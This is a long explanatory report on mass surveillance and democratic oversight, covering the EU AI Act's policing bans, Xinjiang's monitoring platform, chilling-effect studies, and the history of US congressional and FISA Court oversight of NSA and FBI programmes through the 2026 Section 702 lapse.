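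These bans have gaps. Because of the word "solely," police may still use a system that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime. Police may also use real-time identification to find missing people and trafficking victims, to stop an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing these uses, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each one beforehand.

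The Act's largest gap is its exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could therefore run a system that the Act bans police from using, subject only to national law and human rights law. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act's fines since August 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" AI, but not the bans.

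### Xinjiang and chilled speech

People who favour prohibition often point to Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined a mobile app that police and other officials there used to send information to a central system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The group reverse-engineered the app with help from Cure53, a German security company.

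The app had fields for details such as a person's blood type and the colour of their car. It directed officials to investigate 36 types of people, including some who had gone abroad or had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". It also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, along with some ordinary behaviour, such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. Human Rights Watch thought that many, and perhaps all, of these practices violated Chinese law.

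The app alone could not show how the central system ranked people or how many detentions it led to. A leaked police bulletin in the *China Cables*, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published later in 2019, gives figures for one week in June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its internment camps, and detained another 706 on criminal grounds.

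Xinjiang has no independent courts, free press or opposition party, so its example does not show that a democracy with such a system would end up the same way. But the people flagged there would not have been helped by more accurate software, even though the code that Human Rights Watch saw relied largely on simple rules. The government had decided to treat ordinary religious life as a threat, so a more accurate system would have flagged more religious people.

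Bostrom worries that people become guarded when they believe they are watched. Two studies looked for this "chilling effect" after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the revelations, over 32 months from January 2012. The articles covered topics that the Department of Homeland Security associated with terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban". Their views had been rising before the revelations, but then fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and kept drifting down. He did not find the same pattern in the comparison groups of articles.

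Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (first version 2014), used Google's figures for 282 search terms in eleven countries. People rated how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. In the United States, searches for the terms rated riskiest fell by about 2%, a much smaller effect than Penney found. In other countries, searches for some personally embarrassing terms also fell.

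Neither study could follow individuals, so some people may have switched to a more private search engine. Interest in terrorism may also have been falling anyway after the Boston Marathon bombing that April. Penney's comparison articles help rule out general changes in Wikipedia traffic as the cause, but they are less useful for ruling out the effect of news about terrorism. Both studies also measure the effect of learning about surveillance, and a programme that stays secret should have very little chilling effect. A government could therefore reduce the effect by being less open, which would weaken democratic control.

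### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts that someone could in principle establish, such as how much a warrant rule would reduce security. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) cites the PCLOB's 2023 finding that agencies had not shown that searches for Americans were nearly as valuable as Section 702 as a whole. Klein's successful cases show that some searches are valuable, but he does not say whether agents could have got a warrant or used an emergency exception. A count of useful searches that would have qualified for neither would be far more useful to legislators than the share of the president's briefing that relies on Section 702.

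Defenders and reformers also disagree about how much misuse goes unseen. If audits catch nearly all of it, the recent improvement is real and Warner's confidence is reasonable. The unlogged FBI searches are evidence that audits did not catch nearly all of it, at least before August 2024.

Reformers and prohibitionists disagree mainly about whether legal limits would hold once a government had a system that could profile everyone. Xinjiang shows how much harm such a system can do without independent institutions, but it offers little evidence of how long those institutions would last in a country that had them. Anyone who expects them to last has a good reason to prefer warrants to a ban, because a ban would also give up the chance to prevent whatever attacks the system might stop.

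Senators have disagreed about whether searches of Section 702 data show the FBI the content of communications, a question that should have been easy to settle. In June, Cornyn, who sits on the committee that oversees the programme, told the Senate that these searches involve only metadata and that the FBI must go to the FISA Court to see the content. Wyden replied that his bill required a warrant only for content, which would be pointless if Cornyn were right. Klein, who opposes the warrant rule as firmly as Cornyn does, had already told the Senate in writing that a successful search "pulls up a digital copy of a communication".

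## Do legislatures learn what agencies do, and can they stop it?

Cornyn and Wyden disagreed about what an FBI search returns, even though they sat on the same intelligence committee. For thirty years after the Second World War, Congress had no permanent intelligence committee. Instead, a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees dealt with the agencies in private, and most asked few questions.

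That arrangement broke down in December 1974, when the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *The New York Times* that the CIA had spied on anti-war activists inside the United States. The following month the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up an investigating committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. The Church Committee interviewed some 800 witnesses, obtained many internal files and published its final report in April 1976. Its findings on domestic surveillance are mainly in Book II, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*, and Book III, *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports*.

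### What the Church Committee found

The largest programme was SHAMROCK, which ran from August 1945 to May 1975. Three telegraph companies gave the NSA, and the Army unit that preceded it, copies of millions of international telegrams without court approval. In the last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies had worried early on that they were breaking the law, and in 1949 the Secretary of Defense assured them that President Truman approved. As far as the committee could establish, they never asked for such an assurance again.

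In the 1960s the NSA began to receive telegrams on magnetic tape, so its computers could pick out those that mentioned particular people. The FBI, the CIA, the Secret Service and others supplied the names on watch lists, which the NSA also used to search other international communications. From 1967 to 1973 the lists contained about 1,200 Americans, many of them involved in protest movements, and another 450 whom officials linked to the drug trade. The NSA code-named part of this work MINARET in 1969 and left its name off the reports it sent out. Attorney General Elliot Richardson ordered a halt in October 1973. An NSA history declassified forty years later showed that the targets had included Church himself and Howard Baker, a Republican on his committee.

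COINTELPRO, the FBI's programme from 1956 to 1971, went beyond monitoring. FBI headquarters approved 2,370 actions to disrupt political groups, including the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalist organisations and the student left. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people sacked and stirred up quarrels between groups they knew to be violent. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ended the programme in April 1971, a few weeks after burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent copies to newspapers.

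It is harder to establish who outside the FBI knew about COINTELPRO. The FBI had told some attorneys general about parts of it, often in vague terms. Briefing papers the FBI gave the committee suggest that Hoover may also have described some of the work to a House appropriations subcommittee, off the record. In Book II, the committee also faulted Congress for failing to define what domestic intelligence was for and failing to uncover the excesses. It concluded that some members had known of improper activities without objecting, or had even pressed agencies into questionable ones.

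The reforms that followed created much of the present system. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House did so in 1977. Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines in 1976 that restricted the FBI's investigations of political groups. Congress passed FISA in 1978, and a 1980 law required agencies to keep both intelligence committees "fully and currently informed".

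### Patrols and alarms

The new committees were supposed to inspect agencies regularly instead of leaving oversight to occasional scandals. Political scientists had reason to doubt that legislators would keep this up. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways of supervising an agency. Legislators on "police patrol" inspect a sample of its work on their own initiative, through hearings, audits and visits. Legislators who rely on "fire alarms" give citizens and interest groups the means to spot and report violations, then step in when someone complains.

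McCubbins and Schwartz argued that sensible legislators prefer responding to complaints about agencies ("fire alarms") to inspecting agencies themselves ("police patrols"). Inspections take a lot of time, much of it spent on decisions that nobody minds, and can easily miss the ones that people do mind. Someone who complains has already found the problem, and the legislator who fixes it earns a voter's gratitude. Congress can therefore inspect agencies rarely and still keep most of them under reasonable control.

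Relying on complaints works much less well for secret programmes. A farmer who loses a subsidy knows about it and can call his representative. The pharmacist in Ohio doesn't know that her email to her cousin is in a database, so she will never complain that someone read it. Her email provider may know, but secrecy rules usually prevent it from telling her, and the telegraph companies in SHAMROCK kept quiet for thirty years. Without complaints, legislators have to rely on patrols, which they have the least reason to do.

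In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart explains why the intelligence committees do not make up for this. Members of the Armed Services Committee can bring contracts and bases to their districts, while members of the Intelligence Committee spend hours in a secure room on work that brings home few jobs and that voters may never hear about. Few interest groups follow that work closely enough to reward members for it.

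Zegart also thinks the committees' members and staff lack expertise. Expertise matters more in intelligence than elsewhere because outsiders cannot see the material, and most members' personal aides lack the clearance to read it. Yet the Senate limited members to eight years on the committee until 2004, and the House still had a similar limit when Zegart wrote. Both chambers also left most of the power over spending with separate appropriations committees, so an agency that disliked the intelligence committee's instructions could hope the appropriators would be more sympathetic. Congress made these rules itself, so if Zegart is right, greater access to secrets would probably not be enough to produce good oversight.

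### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Total Information Awareness, an early attempt at mass threat detection. Its director was John Poindexter, who had been President Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra scandal. Poindexter thought that terrorists preparing an attack would leave a pattern in travel bookings, purchases and other everyday records, and he wanted software that could find it.

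The research was unclassified, so newspapers could write about it and people could object. In January 2003, Wyden persuaded the Senate to demand a report on the project. Congress cut off the project's funding that September, while the system was still mostly experimental.

However, the same law made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence, and only a classified annex described them. The agencies could use these tools in operations abroad or against foreigners. In *TIA Lives On* (2006), the journalist Shane Harris reported that two of the most important components had moved to a research group at NSA headquarters. The central system was now code-named "Basketball", and software to help analysts anticipate attacks was code-named "Topsail". When Wyden asked at a public hearing that February whether Poindexter's projects had moved to other agencies,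 the Director of National Intelligence and the FBI's director said they didn't know. General Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, said he would prefer to answer in private.

The legislators who wrote the exception had approved the remaining work, so the agencies had not defied Congress. But anyone who read only the public part of the law would have thought that Congress had done more than it had. Classified annexes are still routine. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* gives the total request for the National Intelligence Program, $81.9 billion, and has a classified annex.

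### The warrantless programme of 2001

Congress never had the chance to vote on the programme that President Bush authorised on 4 October 2001. The programme let the NSA collect calls and emails between the United States and other countries without a FISA order when the agency suspected that someone in the exchange was linked to terrorism. The NSA also collected records of Americans' phone calls and internet messages in bulk. Bush renewed his authorisation roughly every 45 days.

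At first the White House told only the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. It later told a few party leaders. None of them could discuss it with colleagues or staff. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand, because he could not let a secretary type the letter. He said that without staff or lawyers to consult, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The briefing had reminded him of Poindexter's project. The programme continued after he wrote, and he kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices.

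Hayden later told a group of inspectors general that no member had ever suggested at a briefing that the NSA should stop the programme. That is weaker evidence of approval than it may seem, because Rockefeller had written that he could not evaluate what he had heard. These briefings may even have made oversight harder. They let the administration say it had informed Congress, while the few members who knew could not call a hearing, draft a bill or ask an expert whether the legal argument made sense.

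The law allowed the president to brief only a group of congressional leaders when he reported covert actions, which are secret operations to influence events abroad. A Congressional Research Service memorandum of January 2006 concluded that limiting briefings in this way for an intelligence collection programme appeared inconsistent with the law. Only officials inside the executive branch forced a substantial change to the programme before it became public. In March 2004, Justice Department leaders decided that part of the programme had no adequate legal basis and prepared to resign, and Bush suspended the bulk collection of internet records.

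*The New York Times* revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005. Congress could then debate the program openly, and in 2008 it passed the law that created Section 702. The law gave the FISA Court a role and limited the targeting of Americans, but it also allowed much of what the president had done in secret and protected the phone companies from lawsuits over their help.

### The secret meaning of Section 215

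Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI obtain business records with an order from the FISA Court. A 2006 amendment required the records to be "relevant" to an authorised investigation. Most readers would have taken this to mean the records of a suspect or someone connected to one. The government argued in secret that nearly all Americans' phone records were relevant, because it needed the whole collection to find the few calls that mattered. The FISA Court accepted this in May 2006. From then on, phone companies gave the NSA daily records of who had called whom, when and for how long.

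Congress renewed Section 215 twice while the programme was secret. The Justice Department prepared classified papers about it before the 2010 and 2011 votes and asked the committees to let all members read them. The House committee did not share the 2011 paper with other members, though its leaders said they had offered briefings instead. Members first elected in November 2010 may therefore have voted without being offered a written description of what they were renewing. The House approved the 2011 extension by 250 votes to 153.

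Wyden and another Democrat on the Senate committee, Mark Udall, knew what Section 215 permitted but could not reveal it. In May 2011 Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out how the government had interpreted the law. The rules allowed him to say little more than that, and hardly anyone outside Congress could tell what he was referring to.

At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." The answer was false. Wyden's office had sent Clapper the question the day before and afterwards gave him a chance to correct his answer, which he did not take. Clapper later apologised for a "clearly erroneous" statement and said that he had not been thinking of Section 215. Several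 senators at the hearing had access to classified material that contradicted him, but none of them could lawfully say so in public.

That June, the public learned of the programme from Edward Snowden's disclosures. Jim Sensenbrenner, a Republican and one of the Patriot Act's main authors, said that Congress had never meant to allow it. In July the House came within twelve votes of cutting off the programme's funding. Section 215 was due to expire again in June 2015, and this time Congress ended bulk collection. Under the new system, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to get those linked to a particular number or other search term. The House passed the change by 338 votes to 88.

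The votes of 2011 and 2015 are a useful comparison because the statute and its expiry date worked in much the same way both times. The biggest difference was that the public knew about the programme by 2015, although a watchdog and an appeals court had also found against it by then. An expiry date makes legislators vote, but they may renew a power they would have rejected if they had known how agencies used it.

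The new system was narrower, but in 2017 the NSA still received 534 million call records, counting duplicates, under orders that covered 40 targets. Some were records it had no authority to collect. The NSA deleted its stock of records in 2018 and stopped using the system soon afterwards. The legal authority for the system lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal.

### The lapse of June 2026

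Congress had another chance to use an expiry date with Section 702, and this time the main features of the programme were already public. The law was due to expire on 20 April 2026, but Congress extended it by ten days and then until 12 June. According to The Washington Times (2026), the House approved the second extension by 261 votes to 111, after the Senate declined to take up a three-year renewal that the House had passed the day before.

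Legislators still lacked some basic information. Supporters of the 2024 reforms pointed to 56 changes the reforms had made to the programme. But when asked what good the law had done, Goitein said "I don't think we know", CyberScoop reported in April. The FISA Court had approved another year of surveillance in March in a secret order. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the order within 15 days to inform the debate, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished in December.

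In early June, Congress seemed to be moving towards renewing the law for three years, with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting intelligence director. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while Pulte was Trump's choice, because they feared Pulte would use the information against the president's opponents. The law therefore lapsed mainly because legislators distrusted an appointee, not because a majority had decided that the monitoring should stop.

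The monitoring continued because the statute's clause on existing court orders lets it run until 17 March 2027. According to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a company that refuses to cooperate faces fines of at least $250,000 a day, while one that complies keeps its protection from lawsuits. Yahoo refused during a similar lapse in 2008, and the FISA Court ordered it to comply.

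Supporters of renewal had warned that the programme would "go dark". Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Michigan Public that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could have avoided. Surveillance continued under a clause that Congress itself wrote, so it does not show that the agencies ignored Congress. But the clause makes the power to end monitoring slow to take effect. If Congress lets the law expire because it distrusts the people in charge, they still control the programme for up to a year.

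If Congress does nothing before the approval runs out, the change will be much larger. The Congressional Research Service explains that the government will generally have to show probable cause and get an individual FISA order for each target. In 2025 Section 702 had nearly 600 times as many targets as individual orders did, and many of the Section 702 targets would probably not qualify for an individual order. Agencies could still collect abroad under Executive Order 12333, and the executive order that two committee chairs suggested in June might replace more of the lost collection.

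Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, which made the timing of a renewal more important. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wants the outgoing Congress to act. Otherwise, he said, "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

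Himes has a practical case, because the new Congress would have only about ten weeks to agree on a law before the court's approval expires, and the old one failed to agree in a much longer time. But his prediction also implies that the newly elected legislators would impose tighter limits. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) describes a letter in which 27 groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, and few members would vote against all of it to stop one surveillance clause.

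As of 4 December 2026, the defence bill had not renewed Section 702. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders had not yet released the final text but might do so within days. Whether the text would renew Section 702, with or without a warrant rule, remained unsettled.

### Why oversight failed and when it worked

These cases failed for different reasons, and a remedy for one would often have done little for another.

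| Cause of failure | Case | Test of democratic control it failed |
|---|---|---|
| No committee had the job of looking | SHAMROCK | Knowledge |
| Some members knew of abuses and did not object | Domestic intelligence before 1975 | Correction |
| A few members knew, but could not consult staff or colleagues | The 2001 warrantless programme | Knowledge |
| The government read a public law in a secret way | Section 215 | Public law |
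| An official gave a false answer that members could not correct in public | The hearing of March 2013 | Knowledge |
| Work continued under a classified budget | Total Information Awareness | Power to end |
| Court approval outlasted the statute | Section 702 in 2026 | Power to end |

Wider briefings would have helped most with the 2001 programme. They would have helped less in Hoover's time, when some members knew of abuses and let them pass, and they would not help a senator who knows that a witness is wrong but may not say so. The Church Committee dealt with that last problem in November 1975, when Church read its findings on SHAMROCK into the public record over the Ford administration's objections. Today's committees can also release secrets against the president's wishes, but the procedures are slow and need the support of colleagues, so a lone dissenter such as Wyden can do little more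 than hint.

Congress imposed its clearest limits after the public had learned what agencies were doing. Hersh's article came before the Church Committee, press coverage of an unclassified project came before the vote against Total Information Awareness, and Snowden's disclosures came before the 2015 reform. Each time, members of both parties supported action and had some leverage over the agencies, such as the power to demand files, a budget that needed approval or a law about to expire.

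One possible exception happened almost entirely in secret. The NSA resumed the bulk collection of Americans' internet records under a FISA Court order in 2004. Wyden and Udall later said that they had pressed officials in 2011 for evidence that the records were useful, that the officials could not supply it, and that the NSA ended the programme that year. This looks like a successful patrol by two members willing to work without public credit, but documents that *The New York Times* obtained in 2015 showed that the NSA had found other ways to get some of the same information, including collecting it abroad, where the FISA Court's rules did not apply.

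## Have courts and warrants restrained mass monitoring?

In 2004 a FISA Court judge authorised the NSA to resume the bulk collection of Americans' internet records. For 26 years the court had mostly decided whether the government could monitor a particular suspect, but this order required it to judge the rules for a whole programme. The court approved the bulk collection of phone records in 2006, and in 2008 Congress gave it the job of reviewing surveillance under Section 702.

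### One search or a whole programme

A judge who approves a single search knows whose privacy is at stake. To get an individual FISA order for the pharmacist's email account, the FBI would have to name her and swear to facts suggesting that she was an agent of a foreign power. The judge could refuse if the facts were too weak.

Under Section 702, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does not review individual targets. Its yearly review covers only the agencies' rules and their record of following them. According to ODNI, the court issued 278 individual orders in 2025, while a handful of certifications covered the far more numerous Section 702 targets.

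Reviewing a whole programme has some advantages over approving single warrants. A judge who signs an ordinary warrant may never learn how the police used it, whereas the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA Court) hears about every breach that reviewers identify and can demand regular figures. The court can also treat different uses of the same power differently. In early 2025 it accepted search rules for terrorism that it had just found inadequate for drug trafficking. The court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that drug surveillance could target minor figures in the trade, so it was far more likely to bring in information about Americans that the government did not need.

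Critics often call the court a rubber stamp because of its approval rate. By the end of 2012 it had approved nearly 34,000 applications and rejected 11. In 2013 Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, replied that over three months the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters before it. He also pointed out that judges had refused only five of 13,593 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012.

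A high approval rate could mean that government lawyers drop weak cases before a judge sees them, or that judges believe whatever the lawyers write. An occasional refusal doesn't show which is true. In January 2025, for example, the court rejected an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique because the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each place or account involved. Better evidence comes from how the judges found out that agencies had broken their rules, and what the judges did next.

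### Three confrontations with the NSA

In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had been breaking the rules of the phone-records programme since it began in May 2006. The rules allowed analysts to search the records only for numbers they reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. But the NSA also automatically compared each day's new records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met that standard. The NSA had told the court in its reports that all of them met it.

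Walton wrote that March that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". The NSA said this was because nobody at the agency had fully understood how the system worked. For almost three years, judges had been approving the programme based on an inaccurate description of it. Walton let the collection continue, but for about six months the NSA had to get the court's approval for each number before searching, except in emergencies.

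The next confrontation was over "upstream" collection, in which the NSA takes messages from the cables that carry internet traffic. In May 2011, the government told the court that some messages arrived in bundles, such as a view of someone's whole inbox, in which only one message might concern a target. After reviewing a sample, the NSA estimated that it was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. In October, Judge John Bates held that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He observed that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had revealed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major programme.

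The NSA responded by separating out the riskiest bundles and keeping upstream data for two years instead of five. It also agreed not to search upstream data for information about Americans. Bates approved the new rules in November. His ruling stayed secret until August 2013, when the government released it after Snowden's disclosures and a lawsuit by EFF.

In October 2016 the government admitted that NSA analysts had broken the ban on those searches far more often than it had disclosed. Judge Rosemary Collyer blamed an institutional "lack of candor" at the agency for the delay in telling her. She did not renew the programme until April 2017, after the NSA had offered to give up "about" collection, which took messages that mentioned a target's email address or other selector even if neither the sender nor the recipient was a target. This practice was especially likely to pick up messages between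 Americans. Congress prohibited it in 2024.

The end of "about" collection is probably the court's clearest success. Collyer did not order the NSA to stop it, but the agency needed her approval to continue the rest of the programme, and giving up "about" collection was the easiest way to get that approval.

In each of these cases, however, the judges depended on the government to report its own violations, and the reports came years late. Disputes inside the government can add to the delay. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, describes such disputes in *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022). An inspector general found that the FBI's lawyers and their Justice Department overseers often disagreed about basic definitions in FISA, and that poor communication between them substantially delayed reports of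 violations to the court.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

For the first ten years of Section 702, nobody could say how often the FBI searched the data for information about Americans, because it did not record which searches were about them. In 2018 Judge James Boasberg refused to accept this, and the government appealed. The appeal court sided with him in 2019, and the FBI had to start keeping these records and writing down its reasons before reading the results of a search for an American.

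In an April 2022 opinion that the government released in May 2023, Judge Rudolph Contreras described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. They included searches for people arrested during the 2020 protests over George Floyd's murder, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 campaign donors. Contreras still renewed the surveillance programme because the FBI had by then changed its systems and training.

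ODNI's yearly reports show how far the FBI's count of distinct search terms about Americans has fallen since then.

| Year to November | Search terms |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Some published totals for the first two years are higher because they include repeated searches. The 2021 figure is unusual because about 1.9 million of the terms came from an investigation into foreign hackers, in which the FBI was looking for possible victims.

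Much of the later fall came from changes in software and approvals. Until 2021, agents who searched FBI databases searched Section 702 data by default, often without meaning to. The FBI changed its systems so that agents had to choose to include that data, and it required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. After the 2024 law, FBI leaders at first let only lawyers approve searches for information about Americans. They later considered giving some of this power to other supervisors. The Justice Department's inspector general noted that compliance had improved under the lawyers, and the FBI decided not to make the change for now.

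The number of FBI searches rose by about a third in 2025. The FBI gave no reason in its letter to Congress, The Record reported. ODNI says the total remains low partly because of "individual caution", which suggests that some agents may be avoiding searches that the rules allow. Klein fears this kind of avoidance, though the reformers would not mind it much.

The counts have errors in both directions. If an agent runs 50 searches as a batch and only one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. Agents also sometimes record an American's details as a foreigner's. In one quarterly report from late 2024, the government listed 2,275 searches for Americans and 56 that agents had wrongly marked as not involving one.

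Reported compliance has improved. In the reviews the court summarised in March 2025, 171 of 19,364 FBI searches (0.9%) failed the legal standard, compared with 4.2% in the reviews it discussed a year earlier. At one field office, however, 46 of 396 searches failed. The inspector general's favourable review of October 2025 relied on similar reports, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025). Those reports left out the searches that agents ran with the unlogged filter.

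### When the judge sees a name

The case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, shows that warrants for individual targets have their own weakness. Between October 2016 and June 2017, four different judges signed successive FISA orders allowing the FBI to monitor him as a suspected Russian agent.

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications. For example, the FBI did not tell the judges that Page had for years been an approved contact of the CIA and had told the agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. Horowitz found no evidence that political bias had caused the FBI to seek the orders. The Justice Department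 later conceded that at least the last two applications had lacked probable cause.

Horowitz then checked whether other applications had similar problems. FBI rules require each FISA application to have a file of documents supporting every factual claim in it. He chose 29 applications to monitor Americans, and the FBI could not find the files for four of them. The other 25 all contained claims that their files did not support or contradicted. The Justice Department said that very few of the mistakes were material and that none invalidated an order. In 2021 Horowitz reported that, among more than 7,000 applications since 2015, at least 183 had files that were missing, destroyed or incomplete.

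An application with an incomplete file may still be accurate, but the target is not there to dispute the facts and the judge does not normally see the file, so agents have little reason to expect anyone to catch a mistake. Page's case came to light because it was a political scandal and an inspector general spent more than a year on it. Under the 2024 law, the government must tell the judge about any evidence that may favour the target, and the same judge must generally hear requests to renew an order against an American. Both changes would have helped Page, though the first still relies on the FBI to recognise and disclose such evidence.

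### The ruling of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the FISA Court approved Section 702 surveillance for another year. The opinion is classified, so most of what the public knows about it comes from leaks, politicians and unclassified talking points that the administration sent to Congress.

The judge objected to the filtering tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use to sift the raw data, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). Suppose an NSA analyst is reading the messages of the cousin in Izmir and uses a filter to show only those exchanged with the pharmacist. The result is much the same as if the analyst had searched for the pharmacist by name, though an agency might understandably not regard it as a new search, since the analyst could already open every message in the cousin's account.

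The FISA court reportedly treated analysts' use of certain filters as searches for Americans. *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED and *The New York Times*, says the filters let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. The agencies must now "re-engineer" the tools to follow the search rules, according to talking points that The American Prospect (2026) quotes from the *Times*. Senator Alex Padilla says the Justice Department is appealing against parts of the ruling.

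The court had dealt with a similar problem a year earlier, after the Justice Department discovered the FBI's unlogged filter. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later brought back a rebuilt version. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) concludes from press reports that the new ruling concerns another, similar tool, which the FBI appears to have used with the Justice Department's approval. It also concludes from those reports that the NSA and CIA had such tools. If so, the 2025 figures for all three agencies are incomplete, and so is the FBI's 98.9% compliance rate in *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet dated two days after the ruling.

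The court renewed the programme despite finding such problems in it. Refusing would have put at risk the surveillance of hundreds of thousands of foreigners whom the disputed filters may not have affected. The court could instead approve the programme and order repairs, much as Walton did in 2009. This is a reasonable response to a particular fault, but it also gives agencies reason to expect that violations will lead to some engineering work rather than the end of the programme.

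The law gives officials 180 days to complete a declassification review of any FISA Court opinion that contains a significant legal interpretation. In 2025 they released the March opinion on 12 September, just in time. In 2026 the deadline passed on 13 September with no release. In July, Todd Blanche, the Attorney General, had answered "Yes" when asked in writing whether he would meet the deadline. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, had said before his confirmation that the government was "working arduously" on it.

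Senators Wyden and Adam Schiff called the delay illegal and asked to be told by 6 November who was responsible. EPIC requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 October and sued on 24 November. According to its complaint, as described by Rijo (2026) in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, ODNI had agreed to expedite the request but had then not answered two requests for an update. The government had still not published the opinion as of 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

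Some members of Congress have been able to read the ruling. Senator Dick Durbin, one of them, told colleagues in June that it would change how they saw "the role of FISA and the rights of Americans", but he could not tell voters why. If the reports are right, the court did its job by finding the violation, but Congress has spent most of a year debating whether searches for Americans need a warrant while the most relevant ruling on those searches stayed secret.

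### Challenges in open court

People who believe that the government is monitoring them can also go to an ordinary court, but they have to show that it has happened. In 2013 the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to Section 702 by Amnesty International, journalists and lawyers, because they could not prove that the NSA had collected their messages. The government had assured the justices that criminal defendants would learn of the surveillance and could contest it. It then emerged that prosecutors had not been telling defendants when evidence against them derived from Section 702, which they began to do that October.

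Agron Hasbajrami, an Albanian citizen living in Brooklyn, was one of the defendants who received late notice. The FBI arrested him in 2011 at a New York airport as he set out to join a militant group in Pakistan, and he pleaded guilty to supporting terrorism. The government did not tell him until 2014, when he was already in prison, that some of its evidence came from Section 702. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the government could lawfully collect his messages with foreign targets, but that searching for them afterwards was a separate event that had to satisfy the Fourth Amendment on its own. The court sent the case back to the trial court to find out what searches the FBI had run.

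In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a ruling made public in January 2025, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for Hasbajrami's messages without a warrant. If no warrant were required, she reasoned, the government could build up a store of Americans' communications and search it "on demand without limitation". But she did not exclude the evidence, because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time, and Hasbajrami's conviction stood.

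In March 2025, two months after the ruling became public, the FISA Court again judged searches for Americans as part of the whole programme and declined to require each search to pass its own constitutional test. On this view, good rules can make a search reasonable even if no judge considers the person it concerns. A Brooklyn trial judge's ruling does not bind the FISA Court, so it has not created a general warrant requirement. Such a requirement would need a higher court to agree with her or Congress to pass a law.

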